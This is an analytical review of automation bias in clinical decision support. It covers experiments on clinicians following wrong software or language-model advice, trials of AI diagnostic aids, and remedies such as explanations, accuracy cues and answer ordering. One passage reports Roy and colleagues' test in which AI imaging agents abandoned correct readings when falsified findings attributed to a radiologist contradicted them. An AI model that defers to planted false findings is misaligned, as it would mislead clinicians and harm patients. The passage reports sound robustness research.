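With the aid she is right in 0.72 + 0.126 + 0.04 = 88.6% of cases. This is better than she does alone but slightly worse than the aid's 90%, which she would match by accepting every suggestion. To beat the aid while still accepting half of the misleading suggestions, she would have to accept more than 78% of the corrections. She could also keep accepting 70% of the corrections and cut the misleading suggestions she accepts to below a third. Calibrated reliance means accepting more corrections and fewer misleading suggestions, which she can do only if she can tell good advice from bad.

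Her rate of automation bias on the strict measure is 4%, because she gives up a correct answer in 4% of all cases. But she had the opportunity to do so in only 8% of cases, so she was misled in half of them. A clinician can therefore have a low published rate and still be very easily misled, if the aid is seldom wrong. A rate above zero also does not mean that the software did harm overall, since this clinician gains 12.6 points from the aid and loses four.

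Assuming that the clinician and the aid err independently raises the pair's estimated accuracy. If the aid failed only on cases that the clinician also got wrong, it would never mislead her, but it could correct only half of her errors, and she would be right in 87% of cases.

### ECG readers and mammography aids

*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in the treatment of infections, describes an older study of real patients whose ECGs a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. The figures do not measure how often the same clinicians would have misread those ECGs without the computer.

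Mammography aids mark suspicious areas on a breast X-ray, so they can also mislead by leaving an area unmarked. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, a legal article, summarises a study in which some clinicians failed to act on abnormalities that the computer had missed. When a mammogram was ambiguous, they took the absence of marks as reassurance that the patient needed no further examination. A researcher who counted only how often clinicians accepted the marks would miss these errors of omission.

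The same kind of aid can help one reader and hinder another. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, cite an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of sensitivity, the share of cancers a reader detects. With the aid, sensitivity rose by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancer from healthy tissue, but fell by 14.5 points among the six who were best, a loss that an average over all readers would have hidden.

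Roy and colleagues also cite a large study by Fenton and colleagues, which found that mammography was less accurate with the aids. The area under the curve, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.871 with the aids and 0.919 without them. Both results concern an earlier generation of software, so they are poor guides to the accuracy of current products.

Goddard and colleagues noted that most studies found better overall performance with CDS, but that researchers often overlooked the new errors CDS could introduce. Six years later, Lyell and Coiera's *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017) reviewed the evidence on a common explanation for automation bias, that people over-rely on automation when they do several tasks at once. They found the bias in single tasks too, typically in diagnosis, where the advice was hard to check. Osei can check a drug-interaction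 alert by looking up two drugs, but to check a mark on a mammogram she would have to read the image again. Lyell and Coiera also found that few studies had tested the bias statistically against a control condition.

In the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed prescribing errors when no alert appeared and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. Interruptions and more complex tasks did not make either mistake more common. When the alerts were correct, prescribing errors fell sharply.

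### Wrong advice on X-rays

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested whether doctors follow wrong advice because it comes from a machine. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases with written advice, which was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts had produced all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

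Both groups did much worse with inaccurate advice, and the supposed source of the advice did not significantly affect their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they believed it came from AI, but they followed it just as much.

Gaube and colleagues also divided the doctors into types. Among radiologists, 28% got both cases with inaccurate advice wrong, and the researchers called them susceptible. Another 28% got both right. Two cases per doctor are too few to establish that some doctors are gullible and others critical. If every radiologist had an even chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, about a quarter would fail twice and about a quarter would succeed twice by luck. The researchers found no characteristic, such as experience or attitude to AI, that significantly predicted who would be susceptible.

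*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a much-cited experiment that Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI product had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

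| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave some protection, but even the very experienced group was wrong more often than right after an incorrect suggestion. Each radiologist saw both correct and incorrect suggestions, so the effect on accuracy is hard to dismiss, but its size is harder to interpret. Among inexperienced readers, the 60-point gap in accuracy between correct and incorrect suggestions combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. If those readers would have been right 60% of the time unaided, incorrect suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and correct ones raised it by 20. Readers also had reason to place some trust in the eleventh suggestion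 after ten correct ones in a row.

### Physicians with training in AI

Training might reduce automation bias, since doctors who know that language models can produce false information should check what they read. Qazi and colleagues tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, they diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could use their usual references and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

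Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three doctors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

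These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If both groups did equally well on those, the 11.6-point difference came entirely from the other three cases, where the gap must have been about 23 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may not have seen the errors.

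The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune. It does not show whether training helped, because every participant had it. Nor did any group work without ChatGPT, so the flawed recommendations may have left physicians worse off than no recommendations or merely less well off than good ones. ChatGPT-4o is also an old model now. That matters little for how physicians respond to planted errors, but the trial is no guide to how often a current model would make them. (The nudges that *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested are one attempt at a remedy.)

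### Pathologists and a program that made its own mistakes

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used the strict measure and a working program whose errors the researchers had not planted. Their 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, they estimated it again for the same images with the program's estimate on the screen. The program was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, a countdown limited participants to ten seconds per image for half of the images.

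The percentage of tumour cells matters because direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25%. Below that, a test may miss a mutation, and the patient may receive the wrong treatment. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value.

In 560 assisted readings, participants crossed that line to follow the program 67 times. They went from wrong to right in 29 of these cases and from right to wrong in the other 38, or about 7% of the assisted readings. Rosbach and colleagues note that this rate is within the 6% to 11% range in the studies that Goddard's team reviewed.

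The program still improved the estimates on average. Without time pressure, participants missed the true percentage by 13.6 points when working alone and by 11.7 with the program. But they also made nine more harmful switches than helpful ones. Whether the program helped depends on whether a laboratory needs a good estimate or a correct decision at the threshold.

The 38 harmful switches were also probably not all due to bias. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the participant's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the program's had 0.44. Averaging two independent estimates roughly equally is usually sensible, but a pathologist who moves from 20% halfway towards a wrong estimate of 40% ends at 30%, on the wrong side of the line, which counts as a harmful switch under the strict measure. Stronger evidence of bias is that participants still moved towards the program's estimates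 on images where it did worse than they did, although they gave those estimates less weight.

Rosbach and colleagues calculated the 7% from all 560 readings, including those in which the program was right or the participant had already been wrong. They do not report the rate among readings where a harmful switch was possible, which must be higher. But some participants would have changed a right estimate to a wrong one on a second look even without advice, because such estimates vary from one day to the next. A group that made both estimates unaided would have shown how often this happens.

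The experiment gave mixed evidence for the FDA guidance's assumption that urgency makes automation bias worse. Participants made 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. With the countdown, they relied more on the program in general, and their final estimates after harmful switches were off by an average of 28 points, compared with 19 without it. With so few cases, the difference in severity is only suggestive.

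Participants who were more experienced or more confident in their first estimates relied on the program less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. A clinician's confidence in an assisted answer is therefore weak evidence that she has checked it.

### Physicians who saw the outcomes

In the experiments described so far, clinicians had to find the error in the case itself. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) instead gave physicians a series of results that contradicted the software. The physicians, recruited through an online survey platform, imagined treating a rare disease with a new drug. Each saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as "lowly" sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient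 had recovered.

The classification was unrelated to the drug's effectiveness. The drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and did not work in either group in the second. Afterwards, the physicians rated its effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

| | First experiment (105 physicians) | Second experiment (118 physicians) |
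|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct rating in both groups | 50 | 0 |
| Gave the drug to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Gave the drug to "lowly sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating, "lowly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the average physician left about ten more patients untreated in the "lowly sensitive" group than in the other. Going untreated lowered a patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so the label led to about five fewer recoveries per 30 patients in that group. In the second experiment, physicians came to believe that a useless drug worked.

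The physicians' own choices help to explain why they did not learn that the drug was useless. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 23 "highly sensitive" patients, of whom 16 recovered, and 11 "lowly sensitive" patients, of whom eight recovered. The recovery rates were about the same, but she had seen the drug apparently work for twice as many patients in the first group. To discover that it was useless, she had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, including about 19 in the "lowly sensitive" group, of whom 13 recovered. A learning health system has a similar loop, because its advice shapes the records that might have been used to correct it.

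Only part of this is automation bias. In the second experiment, the label accounts for the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings, but not for the 47 points that physicians gave a useless drug in the group the software had called less sensitive. People commonly credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway, and the word "sensitive" also implied that the drug did something. In the first experiment, the rating for the "lowly sensitive" group was almost exactly right, so the label affected belief mainly by inflating the rating for the other group.

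Vinas and colleagues did not tell the physicians whether the system had been validated, and many may have assumed it had. Trusting it was reasonable for the first few patients but less so after 60, though in practice doctors would also have had each patient's history and test results to go on. In the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes to AI and their opinion of this system's reliability had no significant effect on how they gave the drug.

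### Whether wrong human advice does the same harm

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, object that wrong advice from another person does similar harm. If they are right, "automation bias" is a misleading name for a general readiness to accept advice. Removing the software would not solve the problem, because clinicians would still accept errors from colleagues, referral letters and earlier notes in the chart.

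Gaube and colleagues' experiment supports them most directly, because doctors followed the same wrong advice whichever label it carried. An earlier study by Vinas's team also supports them. Its participants were anonymous internet users, and the researchers did not present the classification as AI-generated, but the participants trusted it in much the same way.

*AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) reports an experiment in which physicians deferred less to an AI tool than to a familiar urine dipstick test. The researchers asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to estimate the chance of a urinary infection in written cases, before and after seeing either a dipstick result or the AI tool's prediction. They told both groups that the test detected 80% of infections and correctly ruled out infection in 60% of patients without one.

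If Osei thinks an infection is 50% likely, a positive result from such a test should raise her estimate to 67%, and a negative one should lower it to 25%. The physicians changed their estimates 41% less for the AI tool than for the dipstick, and about a third of them largely ignored the tool. They gave too little weight to its negative results in particular, so they prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI prediction than after a negative dipstick. These errors came from trusting the software too little. The experiment compared AI with a familiar test, so it doesn't show whether physicians treat AI advice differently from human advice.

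Gaube's experiment varied only the label, so it cannot rule out one objection to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, which is that colleagues and software give advice differently in practice. As Gaube and colleagues note, doctors typically ask a colleague after they have looked at the case, and the two can discuss it. Software often gives its advice first and without indicating any uncertainty. A clinician may trust both equally and still catch more of a colleague's errors, because she has already formed a view and can ask the colleague to explain. Software can also repeat one error in every clinic that uses it, whereas colleagues' mistakes vary.

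Roy and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tested AI agents in place of doctors. The strongest model abandoned a correct reading of an image in 10 of 13 cases when a sentence attributed to a radiologist contradicted it, but in only 1 of 13 when the contradiction came from a software tool. The supposed radiologist's finding was presented as prose and the tool's as structured data, so they could not tell whether the source or the format mattered. Their results are not evidence about human clinicians, but experiments on clinicians need to avoid the same confound.

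| Experiment | What the researchers compared | Answers without advice? | Advice from a human source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | Accurate and inaccurate advice, labelled AI or radiologist | No | Yes, by label only |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Right and wrong suggestions | No | No |
| Qazi and colleagues | Error-free and partly wrong recommendations | No | No |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Estimates before and after a program's advice | Yes | No |
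| Vinas and colleagues | Two meaningless AI labels | No | No |
| Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich | AI prediction and dipstick of equal accuracy | Yes | No |

An experiment that could settle the dispute would first have every clinician answer alone. Researchers would then randomly assign each clinician to reconsider without advice, with advice from software, or with the same advice from a colleague. Both advice groups would receive some right and some wrong advice, with identical timing, wording and opportunity to ask questions. The group without advice would show how often clinicians abandon correct answers unprompted. If clinicians did so more often after wrong advice from a colleague, the difference would measure the influence of advice in general. Only a further increase when the same advice came from software would be automation bias in the strict sense. To test the reply about conversation,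 the researchers could repeat the comparison with clinicians who can question the adviser and clinicians who cannot.

### From planted errors to ordinary practice

Nearly all of these experiments use written cases or isolated images. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis has the same limitation. Clinicians cannot examine the patient or wait a day to see what happens, so they lose some of their usual ways of catching an error. They also know that no patient will be harmed if they are careless. Several of the experiments are also small. Rosbach's 560 readings came from only 28 people, and each person's habits affect all of their readings.

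Planted errors are also far more common than designers would tolerate in a product. A quarter of the advice was wrong in Gaube's experiment, as were 30% of the later suggestions in Dratsch's and half of the recommendations in Qazi's flawed group. The clinician in the worked example accepts 70% of corrections and half of misleading suggestions. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, her accuracy rises from 80% to 88.6%. If the aid is right only half the time and she responds the same way, her accuracy falls to 67%. The aid must be right in more than about 74% of cases to improve her accuracy. Experiments with many planted errors can therefore measure how clinicians respond to a wrong suggestion, but not whether a product helps or harms patients overall.

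These experiments may understate how readily clinicians accept each wrong suggestion. People become more complacent when a system has been reliable, so a clinician who meets one error in 200 suggestions may be less alert to it than one who meets three in six.

Evidence from practice is scarcer and mixed. The ECG study found that clinicians accepted a minority of the computer's errors, with consequences for patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in working clinics, found no sign that physicians were copying the language model's content. A classifier trained to distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not did little better than chance. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly between the two groups.

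The trial counts against the fear that physicians will simply adopt whatever a chatbot writes. It is much weaker evidence about automation bias, because it compared all the notes together without separating the cases in which the chatbot was wrong. If the chatbot's errors were rare, the two sets of notes would have looked alike even if physicians had accepted every error. A hospital could learn more by repeating the ECG study with current software. It would find the cases in which the advice later proved wrong and check what the clinicians did. To apply the strict measure, it would also have to record what the clinicians thought before they saw the advice.

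## When a clinician's review improves on the software

In the worked example, the clinician and the aid together were right in 88.6% of cases, compared with 80% for the clinician alone and 90% for the aid alone. Her review would have improved on the aid only if the errors she caught had outnumbered the correct suggestions she rejected.

She had a chance to catch an error in the 8% of cases where she was right and the aid was wrong. She could spoil a correct answer in the 18% where the aid was right and she was wrong. Her review therefore beats the aid alone when:

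0.08 × share of misleading advice resisted > 0.18 × share of good advice refused

She resisted half of the misleading advice, which gained 4 percentage points, and refused 30% of the good advice, which cost 5.4.

The condition gets harder to meet as software improves. Suppose the aid is right in 98% of cases and the clinician still in 80%. She is right and the aid wrong in only 1.6% of cases, while the aid is right and she is wrong in 19.6%. If she resists half of the misleading advice, her review improves on the software only if she refuses less than about 4% of the good advice, compared with about 22% when the aid was right in 90% of cases. Even if she resisted all of the misleading advice, the limit would be about 8%.

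This arithmetic gives all errors equal weight, though missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. It also assumes that a clinician who rejects wrong advice reaches the right answer, but she may replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

Researchers need to measure how well clinicians perform alone, how well they perform with AI, and how well the AI performs alone. Comparing the first two shows whether the software helps clinicians, and comparing the last two shows whether clinicians improve on the software. Many trials compare only clinicians with and without the software, so they cannot show whether the clinicians' review improved on the software's output.

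### Physicians and language models in written cases

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) measured all three. In late 2023 they gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases, based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, as well as their usual references. For each case the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

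Goh's team later ran a similar trial on management, meaning decisions about tests and treatment. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked through five cases, again with or without GPT-4.

Both trials let physicians use the model as they liked. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) instead set the order of work. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case, compare its diagnoses with the physician's and criticise both. One group of physicians saw the model's answer before writing their own. The other group answered first, pasted the case and their answer into the program, and then kept or revised their answer.

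| Trial | Physicians without the model | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 50 physicians (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, 92 physicians | Baseline | 6.5 points higher | Similar to physicians with the model |
| Order of work, 70 physicians (mean score) | 75% | 85% with the model first, 82% with the physician first | 87% |

In the first trial, access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to physicians' scores, and those who had it scored far below the model working alone. They left much of its good advice unused, but they may not have rejected it. The researchers had refined the prompt for the model alone, while the physicians wrote their own and may have received worse answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial tested none of the proposed explanations, which also include anchoring on a first idea and dismissing correct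 suggestions that contradicted it. The scoring may also have favoured the model. Graders gave no points for missing answers, so a physician who knew the diagnosis but listed few findings lost marks that a model writing at length would have kept.

The management trial was more encouraging. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, reports that the 6.5-point gain had a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.2 and that physicians with GPT-4 spent about 119 seconds longer on each case. Mitchell (2025), in *Better Together*, reports that graders saw potential for mild to moderate harm in 3.7% of answers written with the model and 5.3% of the others. The potential for severe harm was almost the same in both groups. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, wanted to know whether the model had improved the physicians' reasoning or merely slowed them down.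 The trial can't separate those effects because it didn't require the other group to think for an extra two minutes.

Everett's trial used the same six cases as Goh's first one, and physicians without the model scored almost the same in both. Using the model raised scores by seven to ten points in Everett's trial, compared with about two in Goh's. Everett and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the structured way of working. That is plausible, but their participants also had more experience with such tools, and no trial randomly assigned physicians to the plain or the structured version.

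None of the three trials shows that physicians improved on the model. In Everett's trial, both groups scored slightly below the model alone, but the differences could be due to chance because the model's score is based on 30 answers. The 90% given for the model in the study's abstract appears to be the median. The graders also scored answers to written cases that clinicians had already summarised. Goh and colleagues warn against concluding from their result that models should diagnose without oversight, because the test did not include interviewing the patient or deciding which facts to collect.

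### AI working alone

AI systems newer than GPT-4 can also collect some of the information needed for a diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of a system that simulates a panel of clinical experts and works through a case in steps. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that it was more than twice as accurate as generalist physicians on complex cases. It diagnosed 83% of them correctly, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026), and chose tests with a lower estimated cost, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

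The study greatly weakens the argument that software needs a doctor to decide what to ask next. But comparing software with doctors does not show what a doctor would add by reviewing the software's answers. If generalists are right less than half as often as the system, they have few chances to correct its mistakes and many to replace its right answers with wrong ones. A specialist in the relevant disease might do better, as might anyone who could examine the patient, which a simulation does not allow.

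There is less evidence on treatment. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) says doctors are still better at weighing treatment options. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* explains why treatment decisions are harder to test than diagnoses. A diagnosis often has one right answer, while a care plan must account for the patient's preferences, the limits of the local health system and how the disease develops over time. Researchers have many validated measures of diagnostic reasoning but have done comparatively little work on measuring management.

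### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year in supervised practice. Its program, AI Consult, has used the model GPT-4o to check the record as the clinician types. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician may open, or a red warning that she must acknowledge before continuing. She can then change her plan or keep it.

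*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the program across 39,849 visits. Outside physicians, who did not know which clinicians had it, rated 5,666 of the records. After a month of getting used to the program, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The raters agreed only moderately about which records contained errors.

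Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients did better. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the program and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failure, such as returning with the same symptoms or needing emergency care, occurred in 2.2% of patients with the program and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the program, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Expert reviewers did judge diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate more often when clinicians had the program.

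Neither study tested the AI alone, which would have been hard to do because the program had only the information the clinician gathered and typed in. The studies therefore cannot show how much the clinicians contributed overall. But Agweyu's team also asked experts to examine 1,000 red warnings and the clinicians' responses, which comes close to measuring both parts of the condition for useful review.

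The experts rated 918 of the warnings as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 warnings fully and 573 partly, and ignored 232. At least 150 of the ignored warnings must have been sound, even if clinicians ignored every neutral and unsafe one, and at most 42 can have been unsafe. So, on a simple count, their review of the warnings lost more than it gained. The experts considered 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified.

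A simple count may be unfair to the clinicians. A clinician who followed only part of a warning may have followed the part that mattered. The experts worked from records, so they might not have known that a patient had refused a test or could not pay for a drug. The count also leaves out the clinicians' main contribution, which was taking the history and examining the patient before any warning appeared.

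### Mammography with one reader or two

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that practice or to screening with AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent mammograms with a low or intermediate risk score to one radiologist and those with a high score to two, and gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

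Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

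The trial shows that a programme can remove one of two human readers from most mammograms without losing accuracy. It cannot show what the remaining radiologist added, because it had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone. It also cannot show how much of the improvement came from sorting the mammograms rather than from the decision support, because the same women received both.

An earlier Danish study suggests that radiologists and software could still complement each other. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* applied an AI system to 249,402 past screenings and compared it with the first of the two radiologists who had read each one. When set to match the radiologists' sensitivity, the AI found 1,292 cancers and the radiologists found 1,291. But the AI found more of the cancers that had come to light between screenings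 (126, compared with 39), and the radiologists found more of those that screening had detected (1,252, compared with 1,166).

The first radiologist therefore missed at least 87 cancers that the AI found, and the AI missed at least 86 that the radiologist found. Together they found at least 1,378 of the 2,033 cancers. To get that benefit without many more false alarms, someone has to judge correctly which of them is right when they disagree. *AI software as a third reader* describes one approach, used in a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, that keeps the readings independent. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any mammogram with a high enough AI score goes to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist flagged it.

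Radiologists who see the AI's result while reading may instead adopt its threshold. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, first without AI support and then with it. With AI they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed, a net loss of 23. They also correctly cleared 71 more women who did not have cancer. They made fewer errors overall with AI, but whether it helped depends on how many false alarms one missed cancer is worth. Because half the mammograms showed cancer, the radiologists were also far more suspicious than they are in ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer.

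### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

If the FDA's test of independent review is sound, explanations should help a clinician reject wrong advice as well as accept good advice.

The first large experiments found no clear benefit from showing clinicians which parts of an image had influenced a model. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference could be due to chance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7%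 with an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a map of the influential areas, but the further gain was not significant. A heat map shows which areas influenced the model but not why they led to its prediction, so it gives a clinician little basis for challenging that prediction.

Language models can explain their advice in words. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group had no help. A second saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a third saw a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, and a fourth saw a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

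| Format of advice | How often the model was right | Radiologists followed it when it was right | Radiologists followed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the first on the list | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges separate cases in which the explanation was correct from those in which it was not.)

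Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the group with no help and 7.2 above those who saw little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them find and correct the model's errors. The table supports this only in comparison with the list, because radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and about as often with hardly any explanation. The reasoning seems mainly to have led them to accept correct advice, and the model was also right more often when it reasoned in steps. The advantage over the other formats persisted when the researchers adjusted for this difference in accuracy. It disappeared in an analysis limited to cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, though that left fewer cases in which the format could matter.

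The model alone diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, more than any group of radiologists. The group with step-by-step reasoning overrode about 70% of its wrong diagnoses, which is about 14% of all cases, but also rejected between 6% and 9% of its correct ones. When these radiologists overrode a wrong diagnosis, they found the right one at most about half the time, because otherwise they would have outperformed the model. Dr. Osei might likewise sense that an explanation does not fit Mrs. Hale and still need a colleague or another test to find the right diagnosis.

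In this experiment, radiologists followed a wrong first choice at least twice as often when it headed a ranked list as when it was offered alone. This counts against the FDA's 2022 warning that software offering one solution might cause more automation bias than software offering several. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so readers choose from it and stop looking for others.

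A persuasive explanation can also do harm. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) describes a study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which primary care physicians and people without medical training judged pictures of skin lesions. When the AI was wrong, its answer alone lowered the lay participants' accuracy by 14.6%, and its answer with a language model's written explanation lowered it by 21.1%. Physicians were less swayed by the explanations. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with an explained prediction and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that was not significant. But with explanations, their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

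This last effect may be the most useful for a reviewer, because if Osei knows when she is unsure, she can ask someone else, even if the explanation has not given her the answer.

### Accuracy cues

An accuracy cue shows the clinician how likely advice is to be right, whereas an explanation leaves her to work out whether it is sound. Qazi's team had shown in an earlier trial that physicians with AI training still followed planted errors. The team tested accuracy cues in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians, all trained in AI, worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a rating with a traffic light. Each rating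 was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). That is a large gain for cues that take a moment to read, although the interval is also consistent with a small effect. The researchers tested both cues together, so the trial does not show whether the general figure contributed. The traffic light probably accounted for most of the gain, because a general figure cannot show which recommendation is wrong.

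A good cue makes review more effective by showing the clinician which recommendations are more likely to be wrong. Suppose an aid makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and a warning light marks 70 of the wrong ones and 30 of the right ones. If Osei examines only the 100 marked recommendations, 70% of them are wrong, so she can reject quite a few good ones and still improve on the aid's results. Only 30 of the other 900 are wrong, so second-guessing those 900 would probably do more harm than good.

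The cue's reliability depends on the models that produce it. When researchers plant an error, they change an answer that the models would otherwise give, so other models can spot it fairly easily. But models trained on much the same medical literature may make the same error on their own, and would then show a green light beside it. A clinician who had learned to trust the light would be less likely to catch that error than if she had no light. When the models do catch an error, a hospital might also ask why the software still shows the recommendation instead of withholding it or trying again.

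### Who should answer first

If a clinician anchors on the software's advice when she sees it first, the obvious remedy is to make her commit to an answer before the software shows its own. This also gives the hospital a record of her independent judgment.

Everett's trial compared both orders and found no advantage in having physicians answer before seeing the model's answer. Overall scores did not differ significantly, and physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most. When those who had answered first then saw the model's advice, their scores on these parts rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. No group reconsidered its answers without the model, so some of those changes might have happened anyway.

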